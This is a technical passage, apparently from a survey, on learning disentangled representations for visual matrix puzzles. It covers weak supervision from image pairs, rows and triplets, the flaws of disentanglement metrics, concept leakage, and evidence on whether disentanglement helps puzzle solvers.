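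The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because a model or data set may have an inductive bias, an assumption or regularity that favours some solutions over others. The standard encoder has such a bias because it treats the uncertainty in each code as independent. If brightness is easier to judge than size, A's codes fit this assumption but B's don't. The bias disappears when the two attributes are equally easy to judge. Even when the bias exists, it may favour a direction that isn't an attribute on the puzzle maker's list.

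To find out how much such biases help, Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models on seven data sets, using the four methods above with AnnealedVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the seed, which often made a run with a poor setting score higher than a run with a good one.

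This casts doubt on the improvements reported for these methods. Kim and Mnih found that FactorVAE separated attributes better than β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality, and Chen and colleagues found a consistent advantage for β-TCVAE over β-VAE. In the larger study by Locatello and colleagues, the methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. However, they fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

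The strength of the penalty is hard to choose without labels, and recent work still adjusts it for each data set. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses DIP-VAE-II as a benchmark with covariance weights from 0.01 to 5. Locatello and colleagues tested whether a setting that did well in one case would also do well in another. On the same data set and measure but with a new seed, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed. They could not reliably identify the good runs from reconstruction error or any other quantity that requires no labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later and longer version of the study, again recommends that researchers state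 the biases and implicit supervision their methods rely on.

### Pairs of images that share some attributes

Pairs of images can provide the missing information without attribute labels. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) generate one image, then a second that keeps a random subset of the first image's attributes and has newly drawn values for the rest. The encoder receives both images but no information about which attributes changed.

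In the earlier example, suppose two panels have the same size but brightness changes from 1 to −1. A's first code changes by 2 and its second stays the same, while both of B's codes change by 1.41. Requiring every such pair to differ in only one code therefore rules out B but not A.

Locatello and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any model that reproduces the distribution of the pairs must be disentangled. The main assumptions are:

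- The attributes are continuous, independent and identically distributed.
- The mapping from attributes to images is smooth and reversible, so that each image determines its attributes.
- The number of attributes that change is fixed and known.
- For each attribute, there is some chance that it is the only one shared by both of two randomly chosen pairs. Two attributes that always change together, for example, would remain inseparable.
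- There is unlimited data.

Puzzle panels break some of these assumptions. Shape isn't continuous. A circle also looks the same however it is turned, so its orientation can't be inferred from the image. Van Steenkiste and colleagues dropped orientation from their dSprites puzzles because of such symmetries. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that pairs will help, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular puzzle set.

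The practical method, Ada-GVAE, also drops the assumption that the number of changes is known. It processes each pair as follows:

1. Encode both images.
2. For each code, calculate the KL divergence between its distributions for the two images.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest of these divergences, and treat the codes below it as shared.
4. Replace each shared code's two distributions with one that has their average mean and average variance.
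5. Decode both images and train on the β-VAE objective.

If the encoder averages a code that differs between the images, the decoder lacks the information to rebuild both, and the reconstruction error rises. This pushes the encoder to store shared and changed attributes in separate codes. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. If the divergences are 0, 0, 2 and 6, the threshold is 3, and the method will treat the third code as shared even though it changed. Locatello and colleagues say that the rule always finds the right number of changes when the encoder is disentangled, but this example suggests that it can miss a small change beside a large one.

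The experiments covered five data sets, including dSprites, Shapes3D and real images of a robot arm, and compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single images. The adaptive methods, which train on pairs, scored better for disentanglement than the single-image methods, and remained competitive even against the best single-image models chosen using full labels. Reconstruction error alone was enough to choose a good model from those trained on pairs. With pairs, the best value of β was usually 1, so a stronger push towards the prior was unnecessary.

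The method worked best when few attributes changed. Labeling one changed attribute for GVAE, an older version, generally improved results on the robot images when no others changed. If other attributes also changed, the label made results worse, because GVAE treats all unlabeled attributes as shared.

Locatello and colleagues also gave their encoders' codes to the abstract reasoning model of van Steenkiste and colleagues, using Shapes3D puzzles. Early in training, encoders with a lower reconstruction error on pairs tended to give higher accuracy, but the benefit disappeared with more training. This is a rank correlation across encoders, so it doesn't measure how many points of accuracy one could gain. It suggests that one can choose, without labels, representations that help a solver learn quickly.

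Pairs are easy to make for a generated puzzle set, because the maker can change one or two attributes of a panel and draw it again. A panel and the rule-breaking version that replaces it already form such a pair. For photographs, two nearby frames of a video may work, since an arm or an object will have moved while most other things stayed the same.

### What labels add

The theorem about pairs has two gaps that matter for explanations. First, it guarantees that each code corresponds to one attribute but doesn't identify which one, so someone still has to find out that the fourth code is size, for instance by looking at a few labelled panels. Second, a code can be any smooth one-to-one function of its attribute, so equal steps in size may not be equal steps in the code. This is harmless for a rule of constancy, because equal sizes still have equal codes, but it can cause errors for a progression.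 If sizes 1, 2 and 3 are encoded as 1, 4 and 9, a solver that checks for equal steps in the code will report a violation where there is none.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses three kinds of partial information: labels for some attributes, pairs matched on an attribute, and pairs ranked by one. It gives conditions under which each does or doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Ranked pairs seem suited to size or brightness, which people can easily compare between two panels even if they can't assign a number to either. Shape has no such order, so it calls for labels or matched pairs. Triplets with an odd one out offer similar information.

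Even a few fully labelled panels can be useful if training has already removed most of the ambiguity. When the only remaining ambiguity is the rotation in the example above, two suitable panels with known brightness and size are enough to determine it. Real encoders mix attributes in more complicated ways and will need more labels. The labels can also help to choose among finished runs, where unsupervised criteria failed.

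### Using the puzzle's own rule

A matrix puzzle already contains groups of panels that share attributes. If its rule is that some attribute stays constant along each row, the three panels in a row should have the same value in the corresponding code. Sahu, Basioti and Pavlovic (2021), in *DAReN*, use this fact to train the encoder and the solver together. Their method resembles Ada-GVAE, with rows in place of pairs:

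1. The encoder converts each panel into ten codes.
2. The method sets aside codes that hardly vary across panels, keeping at most as many as there are attributes.
3. For each remaining code, it measures the KL divergence between panels in the same row and averages over all three rows. The codes with the lowest divergence are the ones that the rule appears to hold constant. Because the average covers three rows, a chance agreement in one row is unlikely to decide the matter.
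4. It replaces the values of those codes in each row by their average and leaves the other codes unchanged.
5. The decoder rebuilds the panels from the adjusted codes. Training minimises the reconstruction error together with KL and total correlation penalties.
6. For the answer, the method puts each of the six candidates into the gap and computes how much every code varies within each row. A small network compares the completed row with the two rows above and scores the candidate.

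The row of light shapes shows why step 4 favours encoder A. Averaging A's brightness code changes nothing because all three values are already 1. Averaging B's code *u* gives 0.71 for every panel. With *v* unchanged, this corresponds to brightnesses of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and sizes of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Both attributes are wrong in two of the three panels, so the reconstruction error will push the encoder away from B's encoding.

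Sahu and colleagues compared DAReN with two baselines. The staged baseline, from van Steenkiste and colleagues, trains the encoder first and then a solver called WReN, which compares panels in pairs. The joint baseline trains the encoder and WReN together but doesn't average codes within rows. The disentanglement score in this table is the FactorVAE score, which is higher when the codes match single attributes more closely.

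| Data set | Accuracy, staged (%) | Accuracy, joint (%) | Accuracy, DAReN (%) | Disentanglement, joint | Disentanglement, DAReN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Modified dSprites | 80.0 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 65.1 | 77.0 |
| Shapes3D | 90.0 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 91.3 | 98.4 |
| Robot arm, realistic simulation | 55.5 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 55.3 | 75.8 |
| Robot arm, real images | 61.6 | 72.2 | 74.3 | 65.0 | 75.8 |
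| Robot arm, toy simulation | 64.2 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 58.6 | 75.3 |

DAReN's accuracy is up to 18 points higher than the staged baseline's, but most of this comes from joint training. Compared with the joint baseline, its accuracy ranges from 0.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher, which is small next to the variation between runs. The disentanglement scores improve much more, by 1.6 to 20.5 points. This gain is more useful for explaining rule violations, since a solver that is no more accurate may still give reasons that are easier to name. The averaging may not explain all of the gain, because DAReN also has a different solver and starts from a partly trained FactorVAE. DAReN did slightly worse than the joint baseline on another measure, the mutual information gap, for the toy robot images.

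The method assumes that attributes are independent and that real-valued codes can represent them. This works for colour, size and position, but Sahu and colleagues found low accuracy when the rule concerned shape, which they attribute to shape being discrete. The number of attributes must be known, and the training puzzles must come with their correct answers, because the decoder rebuilds the completed matrix. The published version handles only rules that keep an attribute constant along a row. The theory allows other rules, but each would need its own replacement for the averaging step.

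Averaging helps the encoder learn from correct puzzles, but it can hide a violation, so anyone who uses DAReN to find a rule-breaking panel must also take the codes from before this step. Suppose the last panel in the light row turns dark, so the brightness codes are 1, 1 and −1. If the method still picks brightness as the constant code, averaging changes all three values to 0.33 and erases the violation.

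### Choosing by the information available

When a generator records every attribute, the simplest option is to train the encoder to predict those attributes directly. Kim and Mnih argue for avoiding labels because they are expensive, people may assign them inconsistently, and people may leave out attributes that are hard to notice. For generated puzzles, mainly the last problem applies, since an encoder trained on a fixed list of attributes may not represent anything outside it. Training on labels is acceptable for testing whether explanations are correct on RAVEN, but it doesn't show that the encoder could discover the relevant concepts by itself.

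Pairs are the better choice for testing that ability, or when related images are easier to produce than labels. They have the strongest experimental support of the options that don't require named attributes. DAReN makes sense when there are many solved puzzles with a constancy rule but no attribute labels. If the labels name rules rather than attributes, a solver such as RAISE can use them. Panels with several objects need an encoder that first separates the objects, for example with slot attention, which gives each object its own set of codes.

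If only unlabelled single images are available, there is generally little reason to prefer one of the four objectives. There is a case for DIP-VAE-II when there are many spare codes, and β-TCVAE is easier to run than FactorVAE. Training several seeds and labelling enough panels to choose among the resulting models matters more than the choice of objective. Without any labels, calling a code "colour" is a guess based on what changes in the decoder's images when someone varies that code, so an explanation that uses the name is no more reliable than the guess.

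## Measuring how well the attributes are separated

The simplest way to find out what a code represents is a latent traversal. One encodes a panel, varies a single code over a range of values while holding the others fixed, and decodes each version into an image. If the shape grows and nothing else changes, the code appears to represent size.

Researchers originally judged disentanglement by eye in this way, as Carbonneau and colleagues note. But a few pictures are weak evidence, partly because researchers can choose the panels and codes that look best. A code that changes only size in an image of a white circle may also change colour in an image of a black square. Visual inspection can also conflict with numerical scores. Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, compared six training methods on simulated images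 of a robot arm and found no consistent relation between five scores and their visual inspection of the codes.

A traversal also tests the decoder, whereas the solver receives its codes from the encoder. Suppose the first code is a shape's brightness, *b*, and the second is *b* + *s*, where *s* is its size. The decoder can recover the size by subtracting the first code from the second. Changing the second code while holding the first fixed therefore changes only the size, so the second code appears to encode size alone. But if the shape is made darker and its size stays the same, both codes fall, so a violation of a colour rule would also show up in the code labelled "size".

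The other direction must therefore be tested too, by changing an attribute and seeing which codes change. The standard scores do this over thousands of panels with known attributes.

### Five scores

The BetaVAE score, which shares its name with a training method, tests whether part of a panel's code stays constant when an attribute does. In the version they used, Locatello and colleagues pick an attribute at random and draw 64 pairs of panels that share its value but otherwise vary freely. They average the absolute differences between the paired codes to form one training example. A linear classifier learns from 10,000 such examples to predict which attribute the pairs shared, and its accuracy on 5,000 new examples is the score.

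The FactorVAE score uses batches of 64 panels that all share one attribute value. For each batch, it divides each code's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole data set, then picks the code with the lowest ratio. A simple classifier assigns each code to the attribute for which it was picked most often. The score is again the classifier's accuracy. For both scores, random guessing gives an accuracy of 1 divided by the number of attributes, which is 20% for five attributes.

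DCI Disentanglement, from Eastwood and Williams, uses a model such as a random forest, trained to predict each attribute from all the codes, to estimate how important each code is for each attribute. Each code's importances are scaled to shares that sum to 1, and the code's score is 1 minus the entropy of those shares, with the entropy scaled to a maximum of 1. A code that matters for only one attribute scores 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With four attributes and shares of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, the score is 0.64. The overall score is the average across codes, weighted by each code's importance.

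The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two codes that share the most information with each attribute. The gap for an attribute is the difference between these two amounts of information, divided by the attribute's entropy. The MIG is the average gap over all attributes. For example, if colour has six equally likely values, its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the top code shares 1.2 nats with colour and the next shares 0.3, the gap is (1.2 − 0.3)/1.79 = 0.50.

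The SAP score uses prediction instead of mutual information. It measures how well a simple linear model predicts an attribute from each code alone, then takes the difference between the two best codes' prediction scores.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues classify BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI Disentanglement as mainly measuring modularity, and MIG and SAP as mainly measuring compactness. The distinction matters for explanations. In the colour example, MIG's value for colour would still be 0.50 if the best colour code also carried size. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) uses DCI alongside MIG because DCI gives a lower score to a code that carries several attributes.

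### High scores for mixed codes

Even a perfect score can be misleading. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, constructed three codes from three independent Gaussian attributes:

- *c*₁ = 0.5*z*₁ + 0.4*z*₂ + 0.5*z*₃
- *c*₂ = 0.4*z*₁ + 0.5*z*₂ + 0.5*z*₃
- *c*₃ = 0.4*z*₁ + 0.4*z*₂ + 0.6*z*₃

Every code mixes all three attributes, yet the FactorVAE score is 1. When *z*₁ is fixed, *c*₁ still has 62% of its usual variance, while the other two codes have about 76%. The classifier uses only which code varies least, and here that code always identifies the right attribute. The large disentanglement gains reported for DAReN are measured with this score, so they are weaker evidence that the attributes are separated than they appear to be.

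DCI can also score too high. In another of Sepliarskaia and colleagues' examples, one code captures the first of two attributes perfectly, while the second code carries little information about either. DCI is still 0.957 because the second code has little weight in the average. Carbonneau and colleagues found that DCI gave purely random codes more than 0.3 when it used lasso, a linear predictor that sets unhelpful weights to zero. They still consider DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, but recommend reporting modularity, compactness and explicitness separately, and reporting results for each attribute. Results for each attribute are especially useful here because an encoder can have a good average but separate size badly, which would make explanations that name size less reliable.

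### When scores rank representations differently

Carbonneau and colleagues compared two ways to encode four angles in eight codes. One stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and the other stores each angle twice.

| Representation | SAP | DCI modularity, lasso | DCI modularity, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Each angle twice | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

SAP is higher for the first representation, and DCI with lasso is higher for the second. Both results reflect the linear predictors more than the separation of attributes. A straight line predicts an angle between 0 and 360 degrees moderately well from its sine (*R*² is about 0.6) and not at all from its cosine, so the SAP gap is large. Two identical codes predict the angle equally well, so there is no gap. Lasso also fits the curved sine and cosine relations poorly, which lowers the first representation's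 DCI score. With a random forest, which can fit curves, DCI is 1.0 for both representations. This is correct because no code in either one carries more than one angle.

The scores disagree in similar ways on trained encoders. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on each of two sets of object images and ranked them with each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were partly reversed. Locatello and colleagues found strong agreement among the five scores on dSprites but only mild agreement on more varied data sets. In *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022), the order of the methods changed most when the comparison included BYOL, a method whose representation has many more dimensions. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) points out that two scores can disagree even if they share the same definition of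 perfection, because they may penalise imperfections differently.

The most systematic recent criticism comes from Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?* They built the codes directly from known attributes instead of training encoders, so any error in a score came from the metric itself. They concentrated on DCI, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and *R*². MCC pairs each attribute with one code and averages the correlations, while *R*² measures how well a model can predict the attributes from all the codes together.

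Extra codes can inflate a bad encoder's score. When the codes were linear mixtures of the attributes, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per attribute to about 0.80 with ten. At two codes per attribute, as in a puzzle encoder with ten codes and five attributes, the scores still distinguished mixed codes from separate ones. Inflated scores are a greater risk for large pretrained models, whose representations have thousands of dimensions.

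Too few labelled samples can cause a similar error. With half as many codes as samples, pure noise scored 0.83 on MCC, because when there are many random codes, some usually happen to correlate with the attributes. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once there is more than about one code for every ten samples. An encoder with ten codes would therefore need well over 100 labelled panels. They also advise reporting the score of a random encoder for comparison.

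*R*² was robust to both problems, but with a linear predictor it can't distinguish encoder A, which separates brightness and size, from encoder B, which mixes them. The study also leaves out attributes with discrete values, such as shape, so its exact figures may not apply to puzzles.

### Leakage between concepts

A concept can predict its own attribute perfectly and still contain information about another. Suppose an encoder's colour code is near 0 for black shapes, 0.95 for large white shapes and 0.85 for small white ones. Rounding the code always gives the right colour, but a solver that receives the unrounded number can also tell large white shapes from small ones. If the solver uses the code to pick the smallest white shape, an explanation that attributes its choice to colour will be unfaithful.

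This is called concept leakage, and most research on it concerns concept bottleneck models, networks that predict named concepts from an image and then predict a label from those concepts alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, as *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), where the predicted concept *Ĉ* carries more information about the label *Y* than the true concept *C* does. In the other kind, inter-concept leakage, a predicted concept carries extra information about other concepts.

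*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to "soft" concept values, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Earlier work had found leakage both when the two parts of the model learn together and when the label predictor learns afterwards from the predicted concepts. Training the solver on the true attribute values should reduce the risk, because the solver then cannot learn what small deviations in the predicted values mean.

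*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) measured leakage by testing each concept output against all the true concepts, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that an example with a given concept receives a higher output than an example without it, so an output unrelated to the concept should score about 0.5. Each output scored highest for its own concept but also scored above 0.6 for every other concept, even when training had covered the full set. When the researchers left one concept out of training, the remaining outputs scored about 0.75 for it, because information about the missing concept was needed to predict the label and the model encoded it in those outputs.

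Adding an unlabelled code to hold whatever the named concepts miss did not reliably fix this. The extra code's AUC for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, and in some runs it could also carry information about the named concepts. For puzzles, leaving size off the list of concepts therefore doesn't stop a solver from using size, and may only make the other concepts harder to trust.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that can detect leakage:

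1. Rank the true concepts by their correlation with the label, weakest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first few concepts on the list.
3. Train a second classifier on the model's predicted values for the same concepts.
4. Compare their F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy. If the predicted concepts do better, they carry information that the true concepts don't.

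The same idea works for puzzles in which only size breaks a rule, with one solver trained on the true colours and another on the encoder's colour codes. If colour varies independently of size, the first solver should do no better than chance. If the second does better, the colour codes contain information about size.

Testing codes one at a time may miss leakage that is spread thinly over several. The Niche Impurity Score, which *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses, accounts for this by measuring how well a concept can be predicted from all the codes that should be unrelated to it. A score of 0.5 indicates no leakage, and a score of 1 means the concept is fully predictable from those codes.

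Low leakage doesn't make an explanation faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds of leakage in four architectures. It defined leakage as the extra information in the predicted concepts compared with the true ones. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for inter-concept leakage, while the leakiest architecture, ProbCBM, scored 0.108 and 0.041. ECBM scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its predictions. These figures come from one training run per architecture, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

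### Correlated attributes

If most large shapes in the training set are white, the usual penalties can favour an encoder that mixes brightness and size. Suppose brightness and size are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9. Encoder A then has a total correlation of 0.83, but encoder B's is zero because its outputs, the sum and difference of the two attributes, are independent. A method that penalises total correlation will therefore favour encoder B.

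Correlation between attributes also distorts the scores. For example, an encoder might produce the codes 2*b* + *s* and *b* + 2*s*. If the attributes are independent, each code has a correlation of 0.89 with the attribute it mostly represents. This rises to 0.99 for the same encoder if the attributes have a correlation of 0.9. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for such mixed encoders as the correlation between attributes approaches 1. DCI scores are instead too low, and in their experiments fell almost to zero for mixed codes that had kept all the information.

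MIG can give a perfect encoder a low score when attributes are correlated. Suppose that shapes are equally often black or white and equally often small or large, but that in 90% of panels the shape is either large and white or small and black. A code that stores only colour then also reveals a lot about size, so the MIG for a perfect encoder is about 0.47 instead of 1.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) proposes two measures for correlated attributes. A code is minimal if it gives no further information about the image once the attribute is known, and sufficient if the attribute gives no further information about the image once the code is known. A perfect colour code is both minimal and sufficient, however strongly colour and size are correlated. A code that is 0.95 for large white shapes and 0.85 for small ones is not minimal, because it still reveals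 the size of a shape known to be white.

If a puzzle generator is available, the simplest remedy is to evaluate the encoder on panels whose attributes vary independently, even if they did not in the training images. This also tests the encoder on rare combinations, such as large black shapes, which need particular attention because changing one attribute to break a rule can easily produce one.

### Choosing an encoder by odd-one-out triplets

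All five scores require the true attribute values. A vision-language model can supply the labels instead, as in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), although the resulting scores differed from those based on true labels. *Odd-One-Out Representation Learning* (Mohammadi, Uhrenholt and Jensen, 2020) needs only an easier judgement, which is to identify the odd one out in each set of three images.

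Their triplets come from a generator with *d* independent attributes. The first two images differ in *k* attributes, the first and third in the other *d* − *k*, and the second and third in all *d*. With seven attributes and *k* = 2, for example, the first two images share five attributes, the first and third share two, and the second and third share none, so the third is the odd one out. The generator draws *k* at random from 1 to half of *d*, rounded down. If *k* is half of *d*, the second and third images are equally odd, so the label is arbitrary.

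The odd image here is the one least similar to the others overall. Unlike with a rule violation, no single attribute explains why it is odd.

To calculate the Triplet Score, Mohammadi and colleagues encode the three images in each triplet and join their codes into one list. They use the lists from 10,000 triplets to train a classifier, made of many small decision trees, to find the odd image. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 more triplets. The calculation doesn't use the attribute values directly, although the generator used them to make the triplets.

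The same information can help to train an encoder. Their triplet autoencoder (TVAE) adds a term to the usual objective that rewards the encoder for placing the two similar images close together. Let *d*₁₂ be the distance between the codes of the first two images, and so on. The model gives the third image this probability of being odd:

Φ(*d*₁₃² − *d*₁₂²) × Φ(*d*₂₃² − *d*₁₂²)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, which turns any number into a probability. If the squared distances *d*₁₂², *d*₁₃² and *d*₂₃² are 1, 2 and 3, the probability is 0.84 × 0.98 = 0.82. If all three are equal, it is 0.25. Training maximises the logarithm of this probability, multiplied by a weight γ, together with the ordinary autoencoder objective for each image.

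The experiment compared TVAE with β-VAE, β-TCVAE and Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs, on a version of dSprites with added colours. Training each method at three penalty strengths, with five seeds for each strength, produced 60 encoders in total. TVAE did best on the BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI and Triplet Scores. The two methods with extra supervision, TVAE and Ada-GVAE, outperformed the two without it.

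The Triplet Score ranked the 60 encoders in much the same order as the other scores. Mohammadi and colleagues also trained 90 solvers on the completion puzzles of van Steenkiste and colleagues. At every training size they checked, the Triplet Score correlated with the solvers' accuracy about as strongly as the label-based scores did. Solvers that used TVAE's codes learned fastest and were the most accurate of those using learned encoders.

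This correlation is promising for choosing an encoder, given that Locatello and colleagues found no reliable criterion that works without labels. But it covers only four methods on one data set, and two of them did better than the other two on everything, so a high overall correlation could mainly reflect that difference. Someone choosing among ten runs of the same method needs the score to work within that method, which is a harder test.

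Another, more basic reason for caution is that rotating the codes doesn't move any two points closer together or further apart, so the distances between images are exactly the same for encoder B as for encoder A. The triplet term therefore can't favour separate codes for brightness and size over a rotated mixture of them. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that TVAE's objective doesn't directly promote disentanglement, but they don't explain its good scores. They also suspect that the Triplet Score agrees with the other scores because the autoencoders they tested happen to align their codes with the attributes, not because the score detects this alignment.

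A good Triplet Score is therefore a reason to shortlist an encoder, but working out which attribute each code represents still requires some labelled panels. These need to include pairs that differ only in size, to check that the colour code stays the same.

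## Whether separated attributes improve puzzle solving

Separating attributes should make puzzles easier to solve. If brightness has its own code, a solver can check whether it stays constant along a row by comparing three numbers. With encoder B's codes, the solver must first work out how to combine them to recover brightness.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues note that Steenbrugge and colleagues tried using separated attributes to solve the PGM puzzles in 2018, with a single β-VAE. But testing one encoder can't show whether separation caused any improvement, because that encoder may differ from others in other ways. Van Steenkiste and colleagues therefore tested whether solvers did better with the more disentangled of their 360 encoders.

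### The 2019 study

They made new puzzles because it isn't clear what a perfectly disentangled representation of a PGM panel would look like. The new puzzles use dSprites images (flat shapes) and 3dshapes images (a solid object in a room), which come with complete lists of attributes. They added five background greys and six object colours to dSprites. They reduced the number of sizes and positions so that people could tell the values apart.

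In each matrix, one to three attributes stay constant along the rows. The generator draws the others at random, and draws again if one of them is constant in the first two rows. The solver chooses among six answers, five of which are altered versions of the right one.

The bottom row alone is not enough to find the answer, because its two visible panels may share a wall colour by chance. Only the rows above show whether wall colour is part of the rule.

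The solver was the Wild Relation Network (WReN), which Barrett and colleagues introduced with PGM. It scores each candidate answer separately. Let *e*₁ to *e*₉ be the representations of the eight context panels and the candidate. The score is

*f*(Σ *g*(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)),

where *g* and *f* are small neural networks and the sum runs over pairs of panels. The network *g* compares two panels at a time, and *f* turns the summed comparisons into a single number. The solver picks the candidate with the highest score. A standard WReN learns its own encoder, but here the encoders were already trained and their weights stayed fixed.

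Each encoder was used by ten WReNs with different settings, for 3,600 solvers in total. Each solver trained on 32 new puzzles per step for 100,000 steps, or 3.2 million puzzles, so it could not memorise them.

In a preliminary comparison, WReNs that learned their own encoder did poorly on average, and some runs never got beyond giving every answer the same probability. WReNs with pretrained encoders did better, averaging about 80% on dSprites and 90% on 3dshapes. WReNs given the true attribute values did well after only a few steps. True values are both perfectly separated and free of error, so this result alone doesn't show which property helped.

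The main analysis ranked the encoders by disentanglement score and by the average accuracy of their solvers, then compared the rankings. Up to about 20,000 steps, or 640,000 puzzles, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy. The correlation was slightly weaker for DCI and weaker still for MIG and SAP. The two best predictors both measure modularity, the property that matters most for naming an attribute. Reconstruction error was a much weaker predictor of accuracy at this stage.

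By 100,000 steps, accuracy no longer correlated strongly with disentanglement, and reconstruction error predicted it better. Van Steenkiste and colleagues argue that a network with enough examples can learn to use entangled codes but can't recover information that the encoder has lost. This fits the results when the solvers were split into better and worse halves. Low reconstruction error helped only in the worse half, where some encoders had presumably lost something the puzzle required, while the FactorVAE score predicted early accuracy in both halves. The researchers advise caution about this split because they based it on final accuracy, which is closely related to the outcome they were trying to explain.

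The study is therefore stronger evidence for faster learning than for higher final accuracy. It also does not establish what caused the faster learning. Van Steenkiste and colleagues noted that disentanglement scores may partly reflect explicitness, meaning how easily a simple formula can extract the attributes.

### The case against necessity

In 2024, Nai, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wider range of models in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. They trained 360 variational autoencoders of the same types and 360 encoders with BYOL, a method that makes two altered versions of an image receive similar representations. BYOL has no term that encourages the encoder to encode attributes separately. Each encoder provided the input for five WReNs and five transformers, which use attention to relate the panels to one another, giving 7,200 solvers, each trained for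 10,000 steps.

The table compares the best encoder of each type, by the average accuracy of its five solvers. MED is a variant of DCI that uses mutual information and suits representations of different lengths.

| Puzzles | Solver | Accuracy, autoencoder (%) | Accuracy, BYOL (%) | MED, autoencoder | MED, BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | WReN | 84.8 | 87.1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 3dshapes | Transformer | 87.0 | 88.0 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
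| dSprites | WReN | 68.7 | 72.2 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| dSprites | Transformer | 66.4 | 78.1 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

BYOL's leads on 3dshapes are small compared with the standard deviation between solvers, which was as high as 6.4 points. But nothing in the table suggests that BYOL's entangled codes put it at a disadvantage. Its solvers also learned about as fast on 3dshapes as those using disentangled codes, which weakens the claim that a solver needs disentangled codes to learn quickly.

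The comparison is imperfect because BYOL gave a solver more numbers to work with, 32 to 256 per panel against the autoencoders' ten. Which type counts as more disentangled also depends on the score. On 3dshapes, BYOL encoders averaged about half the autoencoders' MED but had a higher FactorVAE score (96 against 82 out of 100). MED is probably the better guide, since a representation that mixes every attribute can still get a perfect FactorVAE score.

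Nai and colleagues argue that what matters is informativeness, which they measure by how accurately a linear classifier predicts the attributes from the codes. In their view, disentanglement appeared useful in 2019 because disentangled encoders also tended to be more informative. To test this, they compared each encoder's disentanglement score with the average for the five encoders closest to it in linear accuracy. The difference shows whether an encoder is more disentangled than similarly informative ones.

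The next table gives rank correlations for autoencoders with WReN solvers on 3dshapes. The "adjusted" columns use the difference just described.

| Score | With linear accuracy | With solver accuracy, 1,000 steps | With solver accuracy, 10,000 steps | Adjusted, 1,000 steps | Adjusted, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| FactorVAE | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
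| SAP | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| DCI | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| MIG | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| Linear accuracy | – | 0.57 | 0.86 | – | – |

At 10,000 steps, linear accuracy predicts solver accuracy far better than any disentanglement score, and the adjusted correlations are close to zero. For BYOL encoders, linear accuracy also correlates positively with WReN accuracy (0.72 at 10,000 steps), while the disentanglement scores correlate negatively with it.

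### Does informativeness explain the 2019 result?

If the FactorVAE score were related to solver accuracy only through linear accuracy, its correlation with solver accuracy should be about the product of two other correlations, that between the FactorVAE score and linear accuracy and that between linear accuracy and solver accuracy. In the table, this product at 10,000 steps is 0.65 × 0.86 = 0.56, and the observed correlation is 0.57. Informativeness can therefore account for nearly all of the correlation at that stage.

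It fits the data less well at 1,000 steps, when a solver has seen only 32,000 puzzles. The product there is 0.65 × 0.57 = 0.37, but the observed correlation is 0.56. For MIG, the product is 0.03 and the observed correlation is 0.36. Nai and colleagues accept that disentanglement gives a small extra benefit at the start of training. In their data, this benefit had mostly disappeared by 5,000 steps.

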